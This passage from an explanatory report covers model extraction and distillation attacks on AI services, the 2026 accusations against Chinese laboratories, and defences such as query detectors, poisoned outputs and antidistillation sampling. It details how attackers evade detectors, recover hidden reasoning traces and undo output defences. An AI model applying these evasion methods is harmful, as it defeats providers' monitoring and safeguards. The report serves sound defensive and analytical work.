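This is the label-only loss from above, summed over the whole answer. In 2023 several groups trained small open models this way to make chatbots. *DistillGuard* (2026) cites three of these chatbots, Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, as evidence that small models can acquire substantial capabilities from the outputs of proprietary ones.

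Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues disputed this the same year in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed a large gap. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, the student models had learned ChatGPT's style but were not nearly as reliable on facts. A few thousand answers can teach a student model how to lay out a helpful reply, but they contain only a small fraction of the teacher model's knowledge.

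### Learning from reasoning traces

Mathematics and programming depend less on stored facts and more on working through steps, and a reasoning trace shows the student those steps. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much this helps. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, and the teachers were three commercial models that were current in early 2026. They tested the student on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, which consists of harder competition problems:

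| Student's training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The main experiments in the paper used about 5,000 training problems for each test, which is very few for a gain of 50 percentage points on GSM8K. But some of that gain may not be ability taken from the teacher. A student trained on final answers alone learns to reply without working anything out, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning to write down the steps. The score of 0.8% before training also suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Training a student on GSM8K's human-written solutions would have shown how much the teacher's traces added.

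The benefit was much smaller on MATH, where the best traces raised the score by five points over final answers alone and Gemini's traces raised it by less than one.

The main experiments, in which the teacher was an open model with 7 billion parameters, show more clearly how far the student remains behind its teacher. The teacher solved 87% of the GSM8K problems and the student about 57%. On MATH the figures were 62% and 15%. Allouah and colleagues cut the teacher's traces off at 1,024 tokens, which probably hurt the results on MATH, where solutions tend to be longer. They also tried giving more weight in training to the traces that seemed most useful to the student, but this made almost no difference when the traces were unaltered.

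The teacher in those experiments was itself distilled. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a model from the Qwen family on about 800,000 examples curated with its own, much larger reasoning model, R1. The teacher was trained on about 160 times as many examples as the Llama student and was far better at mathematics. But it was also larger and built from a different base model, so the comparison does not show how much the extra examples contributed.

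*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points to evidence that small models can struggle to learn from stronger models' reasoning traces, even when the traces are correct. To test whether a trace suits the small model, or student, it proposes giving the student the first part of the solution, letting it finish, and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) addresses the same difficulty. A trace that gives little more than the conclusion leaves out the reasoning, while a detailed derivation may be hard for the student to learn from because of its form. The paper's method takes the student's own attempts at a problem, revises and repairs them, and trains the student on selected results. An attacker may therefore gain more by reworking a stolen trace than by copying it word for word.

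### How to compare extraction attacks

It is tempting to line up the figures from different papers and declare one attack the best. Oliynyk and colleagues explain why this rarely works. They collected 97 papers on copying models' behaviour and analysed the 47 that attack image classifiers. They then sorted the attacks by what the attacker knows:

- The attacker's data may come from the same source as the victim's training data, from another source on the same subject, or from an unrelated one, or there may be no real data at all.
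- The service may return labels, probabilities, or explanations of which parts of an image mattered.
- The student may or may not have the same architecture as the victim model.

These possibilities combine into 24 settings, and papers can be compared directly and fairly only if they share a setting. A quarter of the settings had no papers, and no setting had more than 11. Few papers stated their assumptions, so Oliynyk and colleagues had to infer most of them from the experiments.

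The labels that papers use can be misleading. Some call an attack "data-free" only if it involves no real images at any stage, while others use the term if the student never sees a real image, even if the attacker trained the generator on real photographs. Pretraining causes a similar problem. A student that has already learned from millions of images, perhaps the same ones as the victim model, needs less from the victim's answers, yet 29 of the 47 papers did not say whether the student was pretrained. In the Knockoff Nets results above, the victim and the student had both been pretrained on ImageNet, so some of their resemblance did not come from the queries.

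Query counts are also hard to compare, because some papers report the most queries the attacker was allowed and others report how many the student needed before it stopped improving. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries. A survey of practitioners cited by Oliynyk and colleagues found that most deployed models accept no outside queries, although unlimited access was the second most common answer. The figures also cover a narrow range of victim models. All but two of the 47 papers attacked models trained on CIFAR-10 or on one of two simple image collections, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and none attacked newer designs such as vision transformers.

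A fair evaluation therefore states the attacker's data and any overlap with the victim's, both models' architectures, any pretrained weights, the form of the answers and the query budget, which should include queries used to check the student's progress. Oliynyk and colleagues also ask researchers to report both accuracy and fidelity on an unmodified test set, alongside the victim's accuracy, and to relate the number of queries to the size of the victim's training set or the difficulty of its task. Researchers should compare the new attack with earlier ones that make the same assumptions, and switch off each of its components in turn to see what it contributes.

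For language models, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) separates the query budget, which limits how many times the attacker can call the service, from the data budget, which limits how many different prompts the attacker has. An attacker with 5,000 good mathematics problems and 20,000 queries can ask for four solutions to each problem and keep the correct ones. The attacker can buy more queries from the provider, but good new prompts are hard to produce in bulk. The paper sets no budget for filtering and training, because the provider cannot control what attackers do on their own computers. Libon and colleagues also want evaluations to describe the interface, including whether it returns token probabilities, summarises the reasoning, or lets the user write the opening words of the model's reply.

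Published results often omit fidelity. Allouah and colleagues, for example, mainly measure the accuracy of the teacher and the student. Their results show that the student learned to solve about 57% of the GSM8K problems, but not whether it makes the same mistakes as the teacher on the rest.

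## What is known about the copying of commercial models?

The least disputed cases of model theft involve leaked files. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, and about a week later somebody posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and people noticed that it answered much like a commercial model from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Nobody seriously disputed where the files came from in either case.

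Copying through a service is much harder to see from outside, because the provider has the query records, the accused company has the training records, and neither publishes them. Most of what the public knows comes from US companies and agencies, which since early 2025 have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models.

### The accusations

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On 10 June it told the US Senate's banking committee in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, had used about 25,000 fake accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations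 of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories.

| Anthropic's statement | Accused | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
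| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

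The two Alibaba figures overlap in May and early June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day, and reaching 151 million by the end of July would require an average of about 2.2 million a day after 5 June. Such an increase is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million, but Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

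Some of the requests came from the accused companies' own customers. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had secretly forwarded customers' requests for its Kimi models to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and had presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It accused DeepSeek of doing the same with some of its customers' requests. Both companies allegedly saved exchanges for training. If requests were forwarded in this way, anyone comparing Kimi or DeepSeek with Claude at the time could have mistaken Claude's own answers for those of a copied model.

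On 30 September, OpenAI described a smaller operation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. From early July, people got its models to reproduce reasoning that the service normally withholds, without breaking the encryption or entering a database. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the company's figures of 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but did not know whether all of it was connected. OpenAI's prompt count is much smaller than Anthropic's because it covers only prompts that fitted one extraction pattern over two days.

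Google published a report on distillation attacks earlier in 2026. Johnson writes that Google's security experts are among those who say Chinese companies obtain thousands of accounts through black or grey markets.

By then, the US government had made the same accusation. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider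 distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

### What the attributions rest on

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anyone there who wants to use it, whether for distillation or ordinary programming, needs an intermediary, and resellers provide access through networks of accounts opened under false identities. Using such a network is therefore weak evidence of distillation. To accuse a particular laboratory, the provider has to show that many accounts are linked and are collecting training data, and identify who is behind them.

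Network addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic help show that accounts are linked, and Anthropic found all three in its February investigations. To judge whether the accounts were being used to copy Claude, it relied on the content of their requests. The accounts sent huge numbers of near-identical prompts, concentrated on skills such as coding and step-by-step reasoning. A company testing its own product against Claude would also send repetitive prompts, but would be unlikely to send millions a day.

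Identifying the customer is the hardest part, because one reseller can serve several laboratories. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in a pool of accounts that Alibaba was also using. It had to separate the three companies' traffic, and a mistake would count one company's exchanges toward another's total. Purchased data is even harder to trace. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had logged while serving other users, so those users, not SenseTime, would appear in Claude's records.

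The strongest publicly reported clue is request metadata, the technical information sent with a query. Anthropic said that it used this metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the metadata. A name in a request could be false, but a consistent set of names, addresses and working habits would be difficult to fake over millions of exchanges.

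The timing evidence against MiniMax is more ambiguous. Anthropic saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but ordinary customers also switch when a better model comes out. The traffic also matched MiniMax's public product plans, which is stronger evidence because Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

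Query records alone cannot prove that the answers were used to train a particular model, but in some cases Anthropic claims to have seen more than the queries. It reported that SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so the requests themselves would have included parts of the training process. It also stated that Alibaba had converted Claude's reasoning into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Outsiders cannot check either claim without access to the requests.

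Outsiders also cannot check how often the attribution method is wrong. In some of the February cases, industry partners that had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms corroborated Anthropic's findings, but Anthropic did not name them. OpenAI gave no technical grounds for naming Moonshot and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. This is plausible, since publishing the clues would show other groups what to hide. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic each accused Moonshot that same summer of recovering hidden reasoning, based on separate records. Their agreement is some evidence for the accusation, although the companies share intelligence and may have influenced each other's conclusions.

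The agencies' advisory provides less independent support than one might expect from such a source. Its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the teacher models and the skills taken but don't include the supporting records, and the agencies may have relied on data from the same companies.

### Do the dates fit?

NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Public release dates offer one way to check this claim. Most of the twelve models came out after the original versions of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek kept updating both under similar names, so the agencies may have meant the updates. The table shows which of the twelve were available in time to train each DeepSeek release.

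| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed teachers that had become available since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | none |
| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

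The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

The January 2025 version of R1 could have learned from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not from any Claude, Gemini or Grok model on the list. The March update of V3 could also have learned from Claude 3.7, which had been out for a month. Two later versions had very little time to learn from the newest models, since Claude Sonnet 4 came out six days before the May update of R1, and GPT-5 two weeks before V3.1. Only V3.2 came out late enough to have had reasonable time to learn from all twelve.

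But V3.2 came out in December 2025, and three of the listed teachers were not released publicly until August or September, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them by mid-2025. Either the agencies' period is too short or their list includes models that DeepSeek used later, perhaps for something else. The error makes the advisory an unreliable guide to which model was distilled from which, but it doesn't clear DeepSeek, since several of the other teachers fit the dates.

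The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. A company can train on that model's answers without fake accounts, and doing so is hard to describe as theft.

Release dates also came up in the dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot allegedly trained on data from Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Xian joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness World Record. Two weeks is far too short to build such a model from scratch, but it could be enough for a last round of fine-tuning on answers collected from Fable. The dates therefore limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3 but don't rule out a contribution.

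Anthropic's own September report gives this accusation little support. According to the report, only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the attempt to distill Fable that it describes was made by Zhipu, which gave up. In Moonshot's case, the vast majority of the forwarded requests went to Claude Opus.

### The replies

The Chinese government has rejected the accusations in two replies, neither of which addresses the account records. In July it said that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). After the advisory, the commerce ministry called the American charge baseless in fact and in law, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

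The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article about the June letter. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method. It objects to the lack of permission and the use of fake accounts, and Tian's argument does not address either objection.

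DeepSeek gave a more specific answer about R1 in September 2025, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on the model. It wrote that the web pages used to train the underlying V3 model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that it had not included these answers on purpose. This is a credible explanation for some resemblance to ChatGPT, because people often post chatbot answers online, but it cannot explain coordinated queries from thousands of accounts.

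Several AI experts whom Shen cites called the accusation against Moonshot "political" or "reckless". They argued there was no evidence for it and that a model's outputs are not under copyright in any case. The accusers do have political aims. Anthropic used its February findings to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. This is a reason for someone else to examine the underlying records, though a company with an interest in the result may still be right about its own logs.

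Others accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that authors had sued the company for downloading their books from pirate libraries, and that it settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Critics also cited a separate case over text taken from Reddit. The charge makes Anthropic less sympathetic and raises a fair question about why a model's answers should be better protected than the writing it learned from, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba copied Claude.

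### How much did the copies gain?

Even if every count is right, the counts measure queries and don't show how much ability a company gained from the answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. That does not follow, because a company can collect many answers and still owe most of its progress to its own research, chips and data.

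Also, not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic reported that Zhipu had used Claude to clean reasoning traces, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days, and to grade other models' answers and write practice tasks. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. Such work may be very valuable to a developer, but it is closer to using Claude as an assistant than to training a model to imitate it.

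However, even a small number of exchanges can improve a student model. The Llama student described earlier improved greatly at school mathematics after training on only about 5,000 problems, but it barely improved at competition problems. Depending on the student and the task, Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges could therefore have been very useful, and many of Alibaba's 151 million could have been redundant. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

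It can be hard to tell where a model's skills came from, as with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities rivalled those of Claude Mythos. However, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, and reported that Zhipu had abandoned Fable for another American company's top model. GLM-5.3 may have learned its skills from that model, from Zhipu's own training, or from both.

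ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). His decision hints at how much competitors think distillation is worth. Measuring its value properly would require training the same base model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Only the accused companies have the data to do this, and they have little reason to publish the result.

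## Can copying through a public service be prevented?

Since a service has to answer its customers, its provider can only make copying slower, more expensive or less rewarding. It can put less information in each answer, look for suspicious customers, alter its answers to make them worse training data, or charge more for queries that reveal more. Most of these defences look much weaker once the attacker adapts to them.

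### Returning less

Rounding the probabilities or returning only labels hinders parameter recovery but does much less to stop an attacker who trains a student model. *ES Attack* (2020), which introduced an attack that generates its own training images, tested two such restrictions. On CIFAR-10, rounding lowered the copy's accuracy only from 80.8% to 80.3%, while returning only the highest probabilities lowered it to 69.6%. On MNIST, the copies were more accurate with the restrictions (96.7% and 95.4%) than without them (92.0%), so differences of a few points in these tests may be due to chance.

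Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found in *PRADA* that student models trained on labels alone agreed with the victim model almost as often as those trained on probabilities. Withholding probabilities may therefore hurt honest customers more than thieves, since customers can no longer tell a close decision from a clear one.

Providers of language models go further and replace the reasoning trace with a summary. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether this protects the reasoning. They had a weak language model expand the summaries into approximate traces, then trained a Llama student with 3 billion parameters on these traces. This student did worse than one trained on the full traces. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its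 successful attempts more likely. Afterward, they scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests.

The outcome was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose hidden traces the researchers had extracted for comparison. They think distillation only has to make the student capable of finding correct solutions, and reinforcement learning then makes it reliable. They tested only small students and only mathematics, so the effect on a large commercial model could differ.

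A provider could remove more from its answers, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps that a thief would use to copy the model. Javaheri and colleagues still see some use for summaries, partly because summaries can stop a model from revealing passwords it has memorised.

### Spotting suspicious queries

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA, a detector that compares each customer's queries with one another. For each new image, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. They expected an honest customer's distances to follow a bell curve, as distances between random points nearly do. An attacker who makes new images by changing old ones by a fixed amount keeps producing the same distances. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it scores how well they fit a bell curve, from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if the score falls below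 a threshold.

On a digit classifier, PRADA caught the Jacobian-based attack after 120 queries, only about 20 of them synthetic, and raised no false alarms for simulated honest customers. On a traffic-sign classifier, PRADA missed one of the four attacks when its threshold was low enough to avoid false alarms. A higher threshold caught that attack but raised many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car that photographed each sign repeatedly as it approached.

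Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and adds useless queries to restore the bell curve. They estimated that this would take at least 3 to 10 extra queries for every useful one, which might raise the cost of an attack from tens of dollars to only a few hundred.

Other attackers don't need the extra queries. PRADA relies on attack queries looking unusual, and *D-ADD* reports that PRADA misses Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends ordinary photographs. PRADA also flagged none of the 300,000 synthetic images that *ES Attack* tested it on. An attacker who has data like the victim's can send the same kinds of query as a customer. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran et al., 2024) found that having such data affects an extraction attack's success more than how the attacker chooses the queries.

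### A theoretical limit on watching queries

In 2023 Ari Karchmer proved that, for some models, a better detector could not prevent copying if a standard assumption in cryptography holds. The proof builds on Covert Learning, which Canetti and Karchmer (2021) introduced as a way to learn a function by querying it without revealing what the learner is after to someone who monitors the queries.

The assumption is that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard to solve. Someone picks a secret string of bits, then repeatedly names some of the bits and says whether their sum is odd or even. Simple algebra soon reveals the secret if every answer is true, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it if a random fraction of the answers are false. Covert Learning uses this difficulty to disguise an attacker's queries, which look random to anyone without the secret. The attacker knows the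 secret and uses it to interpret the responses.

Karchmer considered defences that judge customers by the distribution of their queries. Such a defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it stops attackers before they can reverse-engineer the model. If no efficient test can tell an attacker's queries from honest ones, an efficient defence must either admit both customers or reject both, so it can't be complete and sound at once. The theorem has four premises:

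- The defence runs efficiently and relies only on the queries.
- It meets a basic form of completeness.
- A decision tree of moderate (polynomial) size can compute the model. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input.
- Learning Parity with Noise is hard even for algorithms with subexponential running time, which is far more than efficient algorithms are allowed.

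The theorem does not cover image classifiers or language models that no such tree can compute. Karchmer extended the attack to a wider range of honest query distributions, but only for functions that depend on very few features, and only where the features vary independently, unlike the pixels of a photograph. A defence that is not provably secure may still succeed against every attack now in use, and a provider can use evidence from outside the queries, such as payment records.

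Karchmer also proved that a model is safe from extraction if a defence confines attackers to honest-looking queries and the model is hard to learn from ordinary examples.

### Altering the answers

Instead of turning suspects away, a service can give answers that are bad for training. Orekondy and colleagues published a defence of this kind, prediction poisoning, in 2020. As *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) explains, it mixes the model's true probabilities $p$ with a poisoning distribution $q$:

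$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,q$$

The defender chooses $q$ so that training on $p'$ moves the student's parameters in a direction as different as possible from training on $p$. Suppose the true probabilities for cat, dog and fox are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and $q$ gives fox a probability of 1. With $\alpha = 0.3$ the service returns 0.47, 0.17 and 0.36. The top answer is still cat, but the student learns to give fox a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.09. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the top answer becomes fox, and an honest customer gets a wrong answer.

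*How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) replaced the heuristic search for the best alteration to the returned probabilities with a provably optimal calculation. However, *D-ADD* notes that an attacker who keeps only the top label removes any alteration that leaves that label unchanged.

The defender then has to give some wrong labels. In tests on CIFAR-10 in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), a stronger setting of prediction poisoning cut the victim model's accuracy from 91.6% to 89.5%. Another defence, adaptive misinformation, which gives wrong answers mainly to inputs unlike the model's training data, cut accuracy to 85.1% at its strongest setting. Even wrong labels may only slow the attacker down. For two-class classifiers, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that randomised answers raise the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor.

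*MISLEADER* (2025) trains a replacement for the victim model that matches the original on ordinary inputs but is hard to copy. Training alternates between improving a simulated thief's copy and adjusting the replacement so that the copy matches it as little as possible on altered inputs like those an attacker might send. The service runs several such replacements and averages their probabilities, so each answer takes more computation. The method still depends on attack queries looking different from honest ones, because it has to answer ordinary inputs well.

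### Antidistillation sampling

For language models, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, alter the choice of each token. The provider does not know the attacker's student, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, with parameters $\theta_P$. Let $\ell(\theta_P)$ be the proxy's loss on a set of problems. For each possible next token $y$, the provider wants to know how much the loss would rise if the proxy took one small training step on $y$:

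$$\Delta(y) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla_{\theta_P} \ln p(y;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. The teacher normally picks $y$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(\ln p_T(y)/\tau)$, where $p_T$ is its own probability for the token and the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. The defence tilts this towards tokens that harm the proxy:

$$p'(y) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\ln p_T(y)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(y)\right)$$

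Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $\lambda\Delta$ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second, their probabilities become 0.36 and 0.64.

Calculating $\Delta$ separately for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead compute, once, the direction $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ in which the proxy gets worse fastest. They keep a second copy of the proxy, moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and use

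$$\hat\Delta(y) = \frac{\ln p(y;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \ln p(y;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the proxy does, training on that token would make the proxy worse. Two runs of the small proxy give this difference in probability for all tokens at once. *ADS-C* (2026) applies the same idea to the probabilities that a classifier returns.

In tests by Savani and colleagues, the teacher still solved 70% of the problems while producing traces that made the student perform worse than it would have without distillation. Simply raising the sampling temperature had this effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The student and the proxy came from different model families, so the provider did not have to guess the attacker's model exactly.

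These students trained on every trace equally. Allouah and colleagues also tested adaptive students, which give more weight to the most useful traces. They compared antidistillation sampling with their own defence, Product-of-Experts. It multiplies the teacher's and the proxy's token probabilities, each raised to a power, to suppress tokens that are much more probable under the teacher than under the proxy.

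| Test and defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.3× |

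On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 5 points and the ordinary student's by 23, a trade-off that favours the provider. The adaptive student lost only 5 points, about as much as the teacher. The method also nearly tripled the time needed to generate an answer, and many of the spoiled traces are easy to recognise because they degenerate into repeated words.

Libon and colleagues showed that an attacker can undo much of the damage by cleaning up the traces, and more by asking again when an answer is wrong. At the defence's weaker settings, allowing the attacker two queries per problem restored almost all of the student's accuracy. They also point out that honest users have to retry failed questions. A provider that makes its answers worse must therefore allow customers more queries, and the attacker can use the same allowance.

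Reinforcement learning weakens the defence further. Javaheri and colleagues tried settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two milder settings did almost as well as a student trained on clean traces. The harshest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also made the teacher too inaccurate to sell.

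Some newer defences have done better in limited tests. *Hiding in Plain Sight* deletes ten sentences from each trace. Picking the best of four answers did not help an attacker against this defence, although it worked against antidistillation sampling. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the traces, and the damage survived rewriting by DIPPER, an older paraphrasing model. Attackers now have much better rewriting models and can also add reinforcement learning, so neither result shows that these defences would stop a well-funded laboratory.

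### Raising the price of queries

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that leaves its answers unchanged but requires the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before receiving one. The computer must find text that, when added to a given string and put through a scrambling function called a hash, gives a result starting with $k$ zeros in binary. Finding such text takes about $2^k$ attempts on average, but the service can check it with a single calculation.

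The difficulty of the puzzles depends on how much the customer's queries reveal. To estimate this, the owner trains many models on separate parts of the training data and compares their answers to each query. When the models agree, the answer reveals little about any particular part of the data, and it reveals more when they disagree. The service adds up these estimates for each customer and sets harder puzzles as the total rises above what it expects from an honest customer.

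On CIFAR-10, an honest customer's 9,000 queries took 182 seconds instead of 148. The same number of Knockoff Nets queries took almost 24,000 seconds, about 160 times as long as before. But that is less than seven hours of computing, which would hardly deter a company. The most successful attack, which used 8,000 images of the right kind, took only 163 seconds, up from 132, and produced a copy with 91.7% accuracy.

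An honest customer with unusual data would look like an attacker and face long delays, especially on a slow computer. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts to keep each account's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest preventing this by setting the delay for each query separately, but they leave the idea for later work.

### The American agencies' advice

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that American providers monitor accounts, subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other.

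The agencies suggest monitoring for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscription, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and traffic on the scale of a large business. This is sensible because a prompt that looks innocent alone can look suspicious next to thousands like it. Javaheri and colleagues also think defences that examine many queries together are more promising than changes to single answers, but that existing ones mostly detect attacks after the fact. Attackers can also keep each account's traffic modest. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

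A copying campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them. Providers can address this by sharing intelligence about suspected copying, but they may also share mistakes, and a customer wrongly flagged by one company could then lose access to several services.

The advice to alter answers is the hardest to defend. Even an accurate detector will flag many honest people if distillers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 900 distillers and 999 honest users. Honest users can appeal if the provider suspends their accounts, but if it subtly alters their answers, they may run faulty code or act on bad medical information without finding out.

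Distillers are more likely than honest users to notice secret alterations. The agencies themselves report that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. The alterations might still waste an attacker's time, whereas a suspended attacker knows at once to move on. But the alterations waste little time if the attacker's checks work, and they still harm honest users.

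Refusing a narrow class of requests is more transparent, because users know when they have been refused. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity queries stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. Such safeguards also block requests from honest security researchers.

### Protecting the weight files

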